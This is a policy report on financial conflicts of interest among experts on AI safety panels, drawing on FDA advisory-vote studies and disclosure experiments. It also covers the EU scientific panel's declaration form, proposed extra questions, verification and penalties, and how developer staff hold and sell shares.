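Readers disagree about how to act on the same numbers. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* calls the effect on guidelines uncertain, because the confidence interval includes the possibility that conflicts make favourable recommendations less common. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises doctors and patients to rely mainly on documents by authors without financial conflicts. This seems a reasonable precaution, since a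 reader who can choose between two guidelines loses little by following it, but a panel would lose more if excluding people with conflicts removed its only expert on a safeguard.

The main weakness of the evidence is confounding, meaning that the documents differed in other ways that could explain the result. The reviewers thought the researchers had not dealt with this adequately in 15 of the 21 studies. Some studies compared documents about different drugs, for example, and an effective drug might both deserve more recommendations and attract more specialists to work with its maker. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. But eleven studies counted only ties that authors had disclosed in the documents, so they probably put some authors with undisclosed ties in the comparison group and understated the difference.

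The review found no difference between documents in which most authors had conflicts and those in which a minority did, but it had too few data to settle the question, so it does not clearly support the Institute of Medicine's limit on conflicted members. None of the studies had data on whether a conflicted chair matters more than a conflicted member, so the usual ban on conflicted chairs rests on reasoning about their power over the agenda and the draft.

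Evidence on non-financial interests is thinner still. In one study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, panels with a radiologist recommended routine screening about twice as often as panels without one (relative risk 2.10, confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). But a radiologist's interest is partly financial, since radiologists earn money from screening.

### How FDA advisers voted

Votes are better evidence than documents because members of one committee hear the same presentations and answer the same question. Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled three studies with 17,816 individual votes and found that members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21). Their review also covers the two FDA studies described below, so it does not independently confirm them.

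In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of members' appearances led to recusal.

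For the analysis of votes, the researchers took one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each of 76 meetings. They compared members with conflicts to colleagues without conflicts at the same meeting. Unanimous votes could not help with this comparison, and neither could meetings without conflicts, so few meetings remained:

- For ties to the *sponsor*, the company whose drug was under review, 11 meetings gave a relative risk of 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39).
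- For ties to a competitor, 18 meetings gave 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28).
- For a tie of either kind, 23 meetings gave 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17).

Members with ties to a competitor voted yes more often than expected, which is odd because a member with shares in a rival company should, if anything, gain from a rejection. The researchers checked this result with a simulation that assumed conflicts made no difference. It gave each of these members a random vote, with the chance of a yes equal to the share of unconflicted colleagues at the same meeting who had voted yes. The members actually cast 36 yes votes, while the simulation averaged 29.5 over 100,000 runs, with 95% of runs between 23.5 and 34.5.

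Lurie and colleagues suggest that the sponsor analysis was too small, or that the FDA had already screened out the members with the strongest ties to sponsors. They also suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate that a person is generally well disposed towards the industry. They misread the 1.10 figure as a 10% greater chance that the *meeting* would favour the drug, when it describes individual votes.

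Excluding the votes of members who had any conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings in the sample, more favourable at eight and the same at four, but it would not have changed which side won at any of them. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on later research that also found little practical effect on outcomes.

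A 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which fell outside the study period, went differently. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Recounting the votes this way also assumes that a conflicted member influences nobody else. If such a member persuades two others during the discussion, those two votes stay in the recount. Lurie and colleagues looked for group effects by comparing committees with higher and lower shares of conflicted members. They found no relationship with the outcome, but their sample was also small for this test.

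### Ties to one company or to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) uses far more data, covering 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with financial interests only in the sponsor from members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors.

Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote in two groups. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The intervals in the table are approximations calculated from her p-values. The last column applies each ratio to a case in which 60% of members without ties vote for the sponsor.

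| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Approximate 95% interval | Votes for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.04 to 2.1 | 69% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 64% |
| On advisory boards of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 | 88% |

One explanation for the contrast is that interests in rival companies partly cancel out, because an approval that helps one may hurt another. An expert whom several companies want to hire also depends less on any one of them. This could explain why Lurie and colleagues found no bias towards sponsors, since they did not separate members with exclusive ties from the rest.

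The intervals for the first two rows overlap almost completely, however, so the data do not firmly establish that the two groups behave differently. They show a bias among members with exclusive ties but leave open whether members with several ties have a smaller bias or none. The figure for advisory boards is large, but its interval is so wide that the true effect could be modest or very large.

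On an AI panel, the engineer with unsold shares in her former employer clearly has an exclusive tie. A professor with grants from four competing developers looks more like Pham-Kanter's second group when the panel judges one company's filters. Her ties would offset each other much less if the panel were deciding whether all developers must run an expensive new test, because all four funders would want the same answer. A rule that treated several ties as safer than one would have to depend on what the panel is deciding.

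### Influence or selection

Suppose a developer pays ten researchers for advice, and all ten later judge its safeguards adequate. The payments may have made them more lenient, or the developer may have hired them because they already thought well of its approach, as a company has every reason to do. The votes would look the same in either case.

Comparing whole documents is the least effective way to distinguish influence from selection, because the documents often concern different products and their conclusions may differ because of product quality. Comparing votes within a meeting removes that problem, since everyone is judging the same drug on the same evidence, but the members themselves still differ. Those with ties may have been more optimistic about new drugs before any company approached them, and Lurie's result for competitors fits that explanation better than simple self-interest.

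Pham-Kanter's contrast is some evidence that a general fondness for industry isn't the whole explanation, since that attitude should also show up among members with ties to several companies. But a company can also pick people who like its particular product. Such people are obvious choices for its advisory board, so selection could account for much of the largest effect in her data.

The FDA tightened its criteria for conflicts in 2008, and Nejstgaard and colleagues note that the one pooled study of committee reports from 2008 onwards found a weaker association than the other three. Stricter screening may explain the difference, but the drugs, committees and members also changed over those years.

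Better evidence would come from following the same experts over time and checking whether their votes shifted after they gained or lost a tie. Even this would not be conclusive, because an expert who comes to think better of a company may then be more willing to work for it. Only random assignment would be conclusive, and nobody can randomly assign real shareholdings or careers.

The panel's verdict is skewed whether members' ties shaped their opinions or the opinions came first. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since selling shares or waiting out a cooling-off period may weaken a tie's influence but won't change an opinion that predates the tie.

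### An experiment in which disclosure backfired

Researchers can assign conflicts at random in laboratory studies, so these studies can show cause and effect, at least for small sums and brief encounters. The best known is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes how the researchers recruited 147 students and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator.

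1. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.
2. The estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and guessed its value. An estimator earned more for a more accurate guess, up to $5.
3. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In two other groups they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50.
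4. One of the two groups with conflicts received no disclosure. In the other, a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on a high guess.
5. Advisers also recorded their own private estimates, with a small reward for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how far each adviser's suggestion departed from what the adviser believed.

Everyone did this for six jars, whose average value was $18.16. The results below are averages per round.

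| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

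Disclosure changed the advisers most. Those with a conflict exaggerated their private estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it. The published figures imply an interval of about $0.50 to $7 for the difference. Estimators who saw the disclosure moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who did not, though this difference could be due to chance. But the advice had risen by $4, and the estimators' average error grew by $1.55 (roughly $0.50 to $2.60). The differences in earnings narrowly missed conventional statistical significance.

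The researchers propose two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. In *strategic exaggeration*, an adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. In *moral licensing*, the adviser feels less guilty about biased advice because the listener has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that participants judged biased advice less unethical after a disclosure, which supports moral licensing. The evidence on strategic exaggeration was more mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back for fear that listeners would dismiss an obviously inflated figure.

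The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars even without a conflict. A little exaggeration could therefore bring the advice closer to the truth, and estimators who discounted it could end up further away. A second experiment, with 261 people, used estimates of house sale prices in Pittsburgh. Participants were better at this task, each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The average suggestion was about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but they still earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

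Disclosure can also make it awkward to refuse advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the other person picked the worse option. Among people who received bad advice from these advisers, 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict and 52% when the adviser did not. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and worried that refusing would look like an accusation. People were less likely to follow the bad advice when an outside source told them about the conflict privately, when they chose in private, or when they had time to think first.

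A panel member who announces her shares at the start of a meeting could put her colleagues in a similar position, particularly if they work with her elsewhere. Unlike the estimators, her colleagues are experts and hear from other members, but this may help less than one would hope. In another experiment, people who had two advisers gave less weight to the one with a conflict only when they received both pieces of advice at once, they knew which adviser had the conflict and which did not, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

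### When disclosure helped

In all these experiments the advisers could not avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse the conflict. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. They then advised someone who saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the correct number.

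The first experiment, with 97 pairs, repeated the earlier set-up. Every adviser earned more if the other person guessed too high. Disclosure backfired again. Advisers overstated the number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it, a difference of 63 (roughly 23 to 103).

In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers chose how they would earn their money. They could take $5 if the other person's guess was accurate, or accept a conflict of interest and take $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. Of the advisers who knew that the other person would not learn of their choice, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who knew they would have to disclose it, a difference of about 31 percentage points (roughly 12 to 49). With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to eight, and the share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%.

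A third experiment, with 248 advisers, produced a similar pattern and added a group who could decide whether to disclose.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average overstatement by those who accepted | 144 dots | 146 dots | 136 dots |
| Accurate estimates | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Disclosure helped because fewer people accepted the conflict of interest, but it did not improve the advice of those who did. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons, and everyone who refused in the voluntary group chose to disclose their refusal. The conditions also favoured voluntary disclosure, because the researchers told the person being advised whenever an adviser declined to disclose. Advisers have less reason to avoid conflicts when nobody notices that they haven't disclosed.

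Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of experiments that favour disclosure, arguing that it works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the correct number, so anyone who overstated it did so knowingly. An engineer who judges her old company's filters does not know the right answer, and she may sincerely believe an assessment biased by her shares. An adviser who feels no temptation to mislead has less reason to give up the tie.

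Laws that made drug companies' payments to doctors public provide evidence about disclosure outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises several studies of these laws. A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for several types of drug, both branded and generic. The federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure may therefore discourage small ties, which are easy to give up, but leave in place the larger ones that worry rule-makers most.

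Whether a tie is avoidable seems to matter more than whether it is financial. A panel member who knows that the public will see next year's consulting contract can turn it down. An engineer who used to work for a developer cannot undo those years, and may be unable to sell her shares. In her case, disclosure would rely on colleagues guessing how biased she is and adjusting for it, an approach that failed in laboratory experiments.

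### What is known about AI panels

Every study described so far concerns medicine or laboratory games, but there is some evidence about AI researchers' ties. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla counted how many AI professors at a few leading universities had taken money from large technology companies, and found that such funding was common. Their count suggests how hard it may be to find experts without ties, but not whether the money affects professors' judgement. It also predates most of today's market for advanced models and the panels that judge them.

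No study appears to have compared AI safety panel members' ties with their votes, and there are hardly any votes to examine. The EU's scientific panel had held only two regular meetings by late November 2026. The researchers who studied the FDA used public transcripts that recorded members' declared conflicts and votes. Researchers cannot do the same for AI panels unless those panels publish individual votes or share them confidentially.

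Collecting enough data would also take some time. Suppose 15 of the EU panel's 60 members had exclusive ties to the developer under review, and the bias was as large as the one Pham-Kanter found. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 20 recorded votes of the full panel to have a good chance of detecting it, even if members voted independently of one another. Most committees are smaller and would need more votes.

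Surveys that ask researchers about their funding and how dangerous they think advanced AI is could produce results sooner. They would also face the selection problem, and selection could work in either direction. People who think the risks are manageable may be more willing to join a developer, but some of the people who worry most also take jobs there to work on safety. A survey might find no average difference between researchers with and without ties even if employment had made both kinds of recruit more lenient towards their employer.

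## Writing the declaration form and checking the answers

Officials can't assess a tie they don't know about, and often only the expert can tell them about it. The questions on the declaration form therefore limit what every later rule can achieve. The EU's scientific panel is a good first example because the European Commission has published the panel's form, the guidance on filling it in and the law behind both. The form covers past jobs and grants fairly well, but a candidate could answer every specific question on it truthfully and still leave out several of the ties that matter most in AI.

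### The legal test

*Article 68* of the AI Act requires candidates to show that they are independent of any provider, so candidates must resolve any doubt about their independence themselves. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must "actively manage and prevent" conflicts. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a paper from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that active management will be impossible because developers have spent years funding think tanks and academics. If that is right, officials need to know who funds an expert's employer as well as who pays the expert.

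Article 10 of the European Commission's implementing regulation bans panel members from holding jobs with providers, or contracts with them "which could affect" a member's independence. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omits that qualification and rules out any "contractual relationship" with a provider from the time of application. Read literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The regulation's wording is better, though officials still have to decide which contracts could affect independence. A drafter could exempt the standard terms that every customer accepts, and count any other contract that involves payment, secrecy or limits on publication.

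The Act's definition of "provider" is also broad. It includes public bodies, and organisations that release an AI system free of charge under their own name. A university that does so might count as a provider, and most of the panel's members are academics. A panel that wants to bar a developer's staff but not professors should name the developers it means, or define them by the kind of model the panel examines.

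### The eight headings

Candidates complete the form as part of their application. For each "yes", they add details such as the organisation's name, the dates and a short description.

| Heading | What candidates declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment, consultancy and legal representation | Jobs, consulting, legal work and unpaid posts with organisations that have an interest in the panel's field | Past five years |
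| 2. Managing and advisory bodies | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on a scientific advisory body | Past five years |
| 3. Research support | Grants, rents, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support, for the candidate or her research institution | Past five years |
| 4. Financial interests | Investments above €10,000 in any one company, or with at least 5% of its votes | Current |
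| 5. Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
| 6. Public statements and positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in official proceedings, and posts in which the candidate represented interests or defended an opinion | Past five years |
| 7. Close family | Relatives' interests that could seem to undermine the candidate's independence | None stated |
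| 8. Other information | Anything else that could seem to undermine it | None stated |

Close family means the candidate's parents, spouse or registered partner, and any children of the candidate or of that spouse or partner. Candidates declare only the relatives' interests they know about.

If a candidate answers "yes" without giving details, the Commission rejects the application. If she gives details, Commission officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict, meaning that it may compromise her capacity to act independently and in the public interest, or that people may reasonably think so. If they find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint her or appoint her with restrictions, such as keeping her out of certain meetings, stopping her from drafting opinions, or requiring her to abstain from discussing or voting on particular items.

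The European Commission's *Standard declaration of interests (DOI) form* for scientific working groups on health, consumer safety and the environment has the same definition of a conflict. Officials evidently adapted a general template for the AI panel, which would explain why none of the questions mentions anything specific to AI.

### Honest answers that leave things out

If the engineer with the unsold shares applies, she lists her old job under heading 1. Her work on the earlier filters may not appear under any heading, because heading 5 covers only legal rights and her former employer probably owns those. If she lives with a man who still works at the company and they have not registered their partnership, heading 7 does not cover him.

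Heading 4 is harder for her because her shares have no market price, so she has to judge for herself whether they are worth more than €10,000. Options are even harder to value. Suppose another expert has 1,000 options that each let her buy a share for €5, and investors last paid €14 a share. The shares would be worth €14,000, which is above the threshold, but she would pay €5,000 for them, so her gain would be €9,000, which is below it. The Commission's guidance gives no method of valuation. The threshold also applies to each company separately, so someone with €9,000 in each of four developers has nothing to enter under heading 4, although €36,000 of her savings depends on the industry the panel examines.

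A former employee may also have moved her shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where the donor gives up ownership of the money but can still recommend which causes receive it. She can truthfully say she has no investment in the company, but if the fund has kept the shares, the amount she can direct to causes she cares about still rises and falls with the company's value.

Heading 1, read literally, does not require candidates to declare some paid jobs at non-profit organisations. Candidates must list paid work for a "legal entity", which covers businesses and organisations with significant commercial funding, but unpaid posts in either a legal entity or a "body", which includes non-profits. An unpaid adviser to an evaluator funded by donations would therefore have to declare the post, while its salaried director would not. Most directors would presumably list the job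 anyway, and officials would see it on the CV.

Compute credits fall under "non-monetary support" in heading 3, but candidates who think of them as an ordinary research tool could easily forget to declare them. It is less clear whether early access to an unreleased model counts as support. The form has no column for amounts, so a developer's €2,000 travel grant and its €2 million laboratory grant could look alike, and officials could not use the answers to calculate a funding share like EFSA's 25%. Candidates also have to declare support for "the research entity" they belong to. A professor at a large university would almost always have to answer "yes", even if only other departments had received the support.

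Some obligations continue after a job ends. A former employee may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and may lose money or shares if she breaks it. She would declare the job under heading 1, but the form has no specific prompt for the agreement. The agreement could matter more than the job if the panel asks her to find fault with the company's safeguards.

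The form also has no question that deals directly with talks about a future job. Candidates promise to report changes in their circumstances, "including as regards upcoming activities", which would clearly cover a signed contract for a future job but might not cover an interview. Yet a candidate's wish to please a company may be strongest before the company has decided whether to make an offer.

Specific questions would be useful even if heading 8 already covers all these ties, as the Commission could argue. The regulation does require members to declare any interest that may compromise their independence, but heading 8 depends on how candidates think their own ties could look to others. People who are sure that money would never sway them are likely to see little to report. A candidate can answer a specific question with a fact, without admitting any weakness, and officials can later check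 whether the answer was true.

### Questions to add

The following questions would close most of these gaps. "Developer" here should include any company that owns a large part of one.

1. Do you hold shares, options, restricted stock units or any other right whose value depends on a developer, or has anyone promised you one? List every holding, whatever its value, with the number of units, the price you would have to pay, the latest price you know of and the date of that price.
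2. Are you free to sell these holdings now? If not, whose permission do you need, and when do you expect to be able to sell?
3. In the past five years, have you given or pledged such holdings to a foundation, trust or donor-advised fund? Do you have any say in how it invests or spends the money?
4. In the past 12 months, have you discussed a job, contract or grant with a developer, or received an offer of one? Do you expect to do so during your term?
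5. Does any agreement limit what you may say about a developer, or let a developer take back money or shares from you? If you are not free to answer, tick "cannot answer".
6. In the past five years, has a developer given you free or discounted computing, or access to a model or feature that the public could not use? Give the approximate value, the dates and the conditions, including any right to read your results before publication.
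7. Does your partner, whether or not you have registered the partnership, or anyone else who shares your home or finances, work for a developer or have any of the ties listed above?
8. Over the past two years, how much of your research group's income came from developers, and how much from donors who hold large stakes in them? If you work for a non-profit or an evaluator, answer for the whole organisation.
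9. Have you helped to design, test or promote a safety measure that the panel may examine?

The "cannot answer" box in the fifth question is for experts who have signed agreements that they are forbidden to disclose. Without it, an expert with such an agreement would have to break a contract, lie to the panel or withdraw. If an expert ticks the box, officials know to ask more, perhaps by requesting a release from the companies she has worked with.

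A longer form may put people off, particularly those with complicated finances who would know most about developers' systems. Applicants would also have to spend time valuing private shares when most of them had no chance of a place. The Commission already requires candidates to update their declarations before it appoints them or puts them on its reserve list, so it could keep the short form for applications and put the extra questions only to those it intends to choose.

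The regulation would not have to change, because the form is an annex to the call for applications. Members serve two-year terms, and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the current appointments on 1 June 2026, so the next full call is probably not due until 2028. Using the panel's rules of procedure might be quicker, since they must include provisions on independence. Members adopt them by simple majority on a proposal from the secretariat, which the AI Office shares with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Members would therefore vote on how closely officials may question them, but the secretariat would also have to agree.

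### What the public can see

Anyone can now download the 60 members' declarations and biographies in a single file from the European Commission's page on the panel. A "no" under heading 4 can mean that a member has no shares in developers, that she has €9,000 worth, or that she has options and believed they did not count.

The Commission tells search engines not to list the forms, so a search for a member's name may not turn up her declaration. It also promises to publish a declaration only while the member serves, and to keep applicants' personal data only for the panel's term of office. These limits protect members' privacy, but they make it hard to check the panel's work later. If a safeguard fails in 2029, a journalist looking for the ties members had when they discussed it in 2027 may find that the declarations are gone. Researchers would have the same problem if they tried to compare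 members' votes with their ties, as others did with the FDA's advisers. A panel could keep a dated copy of each declaration with every opinion it publishes, for as long as the opinion stays in use.

The UN panel had published much less when it issued its preliminary report in July 2026. Tucker and colleagues note that the report named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not separate money from in-kind support. They say that these gaps and the missing declarations of interests are not evidence of capture, but that the public is being asked to trust the members simply because they are scientists.

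They compare three existing practices. The EMA publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review members' forms in confidence. They favour the most open of these for the UN panel, along with a standing conflict-of-interest committee and rules on recusal. Under the confidential approach, people may answer more fully because only a few officials will read their forms. But outsiders have to trust the committee, and a new panel has not had time to earn that trust.

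Tucker and colleagues are as concerned about governments as about companies, since member states appoint the UN panel and its secretariat is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate. The form for such a panel should therefore require members to state whether their government employs them, funds their research or has told them what position to take. The same questions would suit the international advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. That report can record dissenting views, which help readers see where experts disagree but not who has a stake in the answer. For an expert who serves on several bodies, such as Bengio, one public declaration may be enough to inform readers across all of them.

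Public forms also expose candidates' relatives, who did not apply to the panel. On the EU form, candidates do not have to name the relative concerned, but they do name the company, and a spouse is easy to identify. The Commission leaves candidates to tell their relatives about the publication and give them its privacy statement. A two-part declaration would be fairer. Officials would receive exact sums and the details of relatives' ties, while the public version would give holdings in broad bands and state only that a member of the household has a tie to a named developer. The public needs the company's name to judge the conflict but seldom needs to know which relative has the tie.

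### Checking the answers

In American medicine, officials can check some of what a doctor declares against Open Payments, the government's public register of what drug and device makers pay doctors. The Danish study of underreporting in clinical guidelines found that experts do leave things out of their declarations.

Without such a register for AI, officials have to assemble the record from separate sources. The Commission says the AI Office checks applicants' publications and other public information for conflicts. Several other sources can help, but each covers only part of what officials need.

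| Source | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CVs, professional profiles and old staff pages | Past jobs and advisory posts | Short or confidential consultancies |
| Funding statements and acknowledgements in papers | Grants, compute credits and company co-authors | Support that led to no publication |
| Developers' reports on their models | Outside testers whom the developer chose to name | Testers it did not name, and the terms of their access |
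| Patent, company and charity registers | Named inventors, directors and some large grants | Small shareholdings and options |
| Records of hearings and lobbying | Testimony and work on behalf of a company | Informal advice |
| Declarations to journals, universities and other panels | Ties that the expert has reported elsewhere | Ties that she has never reported |

None of these sources would reliably reveal the engineer's shares. To check holdings in private companies, officials would need a document from the expert, such as a shareholder statement, or an answer from the company.

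Asking developers directly would come closest to an Open Payments check. Each candidate would sign a consent form, and officials would send every developer the same list of names, so that no company could tell from the list which panel member was examining its model. The developers would report any payments, shares, credits and contracts from the past five years. Officials would ask the expert about any mismatch with the declaration form before drawing conclusions, because company records can be wrong and people forget small fees. A developer might also hide a tie to a friendly expert or exaggerate one to a critic, so officials should follow up on its answer with further questions and never decide the matter on that answer alone.

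Officials may soon have another source for checking the answers of experts who work at evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office discussed with 19 organisations how it might score evaluators' financial and managerial independence, according to the European Commission's report. If the Office later collects figures on how much of an evaluator's income comes from developers, the panel's secretariat could compare them with the answers of any member who works there.

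With 60 members, it makes sense to search the public record for all of them, because random checks would miss too much. If six members had each left something out, a random sample of 12 would include about one of them on average, and about a quarter of the time it would include none. Sampling suits slower checks better, such as asking for shareholder statements, because members who know they may have to produce a document have a reason to answer accurately.

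### Changes during the term

Members of the EU panel must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, but the regulation does not require regular updates, so a member who forgets could go two years without looking at her form. EMA requires a new declaration every year and after any change, and EFSA's *Competing Interest Management* (2025) also provides for an annual one. An annual declaration is particularly useful for private shares and options, because their value can multiply after a funding round and the holder may not see that as a change of circumstances. A drafter should also set a deadline for reporting changes, perhaps 14 days, and a shorter one for reporting talks about a possible job.

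A short declaration at the start of each task would catch more conflicts. A member may have no reason to mention a small grant from a developer until the panel examines that developer. This matters for the EU panel because its work is already varied. Members have discussed cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's account of their November meeting. To see information a developer has supplied, members must already sign a statement on how they will use it and keep it confidential. The AI Office could add one line about ties to the developer.

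The Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns a task, but members may also start work on a qualified alert on their own initiative. Nobody assigns that work, so the check may not happen. A member with shares in one developer could begin an alert about a rival before any official checked her form. The panel's rules could require anyone who proposes an alert to submit a new declaration before sending a draft to colleagues.

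The regulation deals with one kind of change in detail. If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must consider whether this could affect her independence in a task she already has. If so, it gives that task to someone else. The same procedure would work when a member accepts a developer's grant or starts job negotiations during a task.

### False and incomplete answers

Candidates for the EU panel declare on their honour that their answers are true and complete to the best of their knowledge. If a member does not meet her obligations, including the duty to update her declaration, the AI Office may take "all appropriate measures" and can dismiss her. The Commission can then fill the seat from its reserve list. The regulation sets out no smaller penalties and does not cover opinions the member has already helped to write.

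Dismissal is too harsh for someone who forgot a €300 speaking fee, and officials whose only clear penalty is too harsh may well do nothing. A written scale would help:

- A member who corrects a minor omission herself faces no penalty, and the secretariat dates the correction and keeps the earlier version.
- A member who leaves out a tie that could have changed her role gives up the tasks concerned while officials review them.
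- A member who knowingly gives a false answer loses her seat, and the panel publishes the reason and refuses to appoint her again for a fixed period.

Officials have to hear the member's explanation before they choose between these steps, since an omission looks much the same whether she forgot the tie or hid it. The penalty-free first step matters because members will not correct old mistakes if they expect to lose their seats for doing so.

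The panel also has to decide what to do about its earlier work. If an alert passed with exactly 31 votes and one came from a member with undeclared shares in a competitor, it would have failed without her. If an alert failed with 30 votes and a member with undeclared shares in the developer abstained, her vote would have passed it. In both cases the panel should vote again. A wider margin would normally make a new vote unnecessary, unless the member was the rapporteur. Her colleagues would then have relied on her reading of the evidence, so somebody without a conflict should reread the documents. The panel should therefore keep the documents and her original declaration for several years after her term ends.

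## Shares, salaries and former employment

Once officials have an accurate declaration, they must decide which of the expert's ties could sway her judgement. They should look most closely at shares, because these can be worth far more than anything else a developer gives an expert.

### How staff come to own shares

Developers' staff usually earn their options and restricted stock units gradually by staying in the job, a process called *vesting*. Anthropic's chief financial officer received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. On that schedule, someone who leaves after two years keeps half their options and normally loses the other half.

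Stock units can have a second vesting condition. The units Anthropic granted its chief executive in 2025, for example, could not vest until the company's registration for a stock-market listing took effect. Until that happens, the holder of such units has nothing to sell but still has a financial interest in the company's success.

### When they can sell

Staff of a private company generally need its permission to sell their shares. The company occasionally arranges a sale, called a *tender offer*, and decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A former employee with shares worth $30 million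 would therefore still have held at least $28 million after this sale, and one who had left after 18 months could not have sold any shares in it.

Some people who still have shares had a chance to sell them. Anthropic planned another share sale in early 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that staff sold less than investors had wanted to buy, perhaps because some expected a better price after a listing. Officials should therefore ask an expert when she last had a chance to sell and how much she sold.

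OpenAI is still private. By August 2026 it had bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a company valuation of $852 billion, 金融界 reported. Staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*) but later delayed its plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027 (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*).

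Anthropic's shares were priced at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but a *lock-up* agreement stops existing owners from selling most of theirs right away. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most owners and up to 365 for the founders, as Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Staff could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them. The staged releases also apply to former employees and consultants, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Someone who left Anthropic and joins a panel in December may therefore want to sell all their shares but have to wait until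 May to sell many of them.

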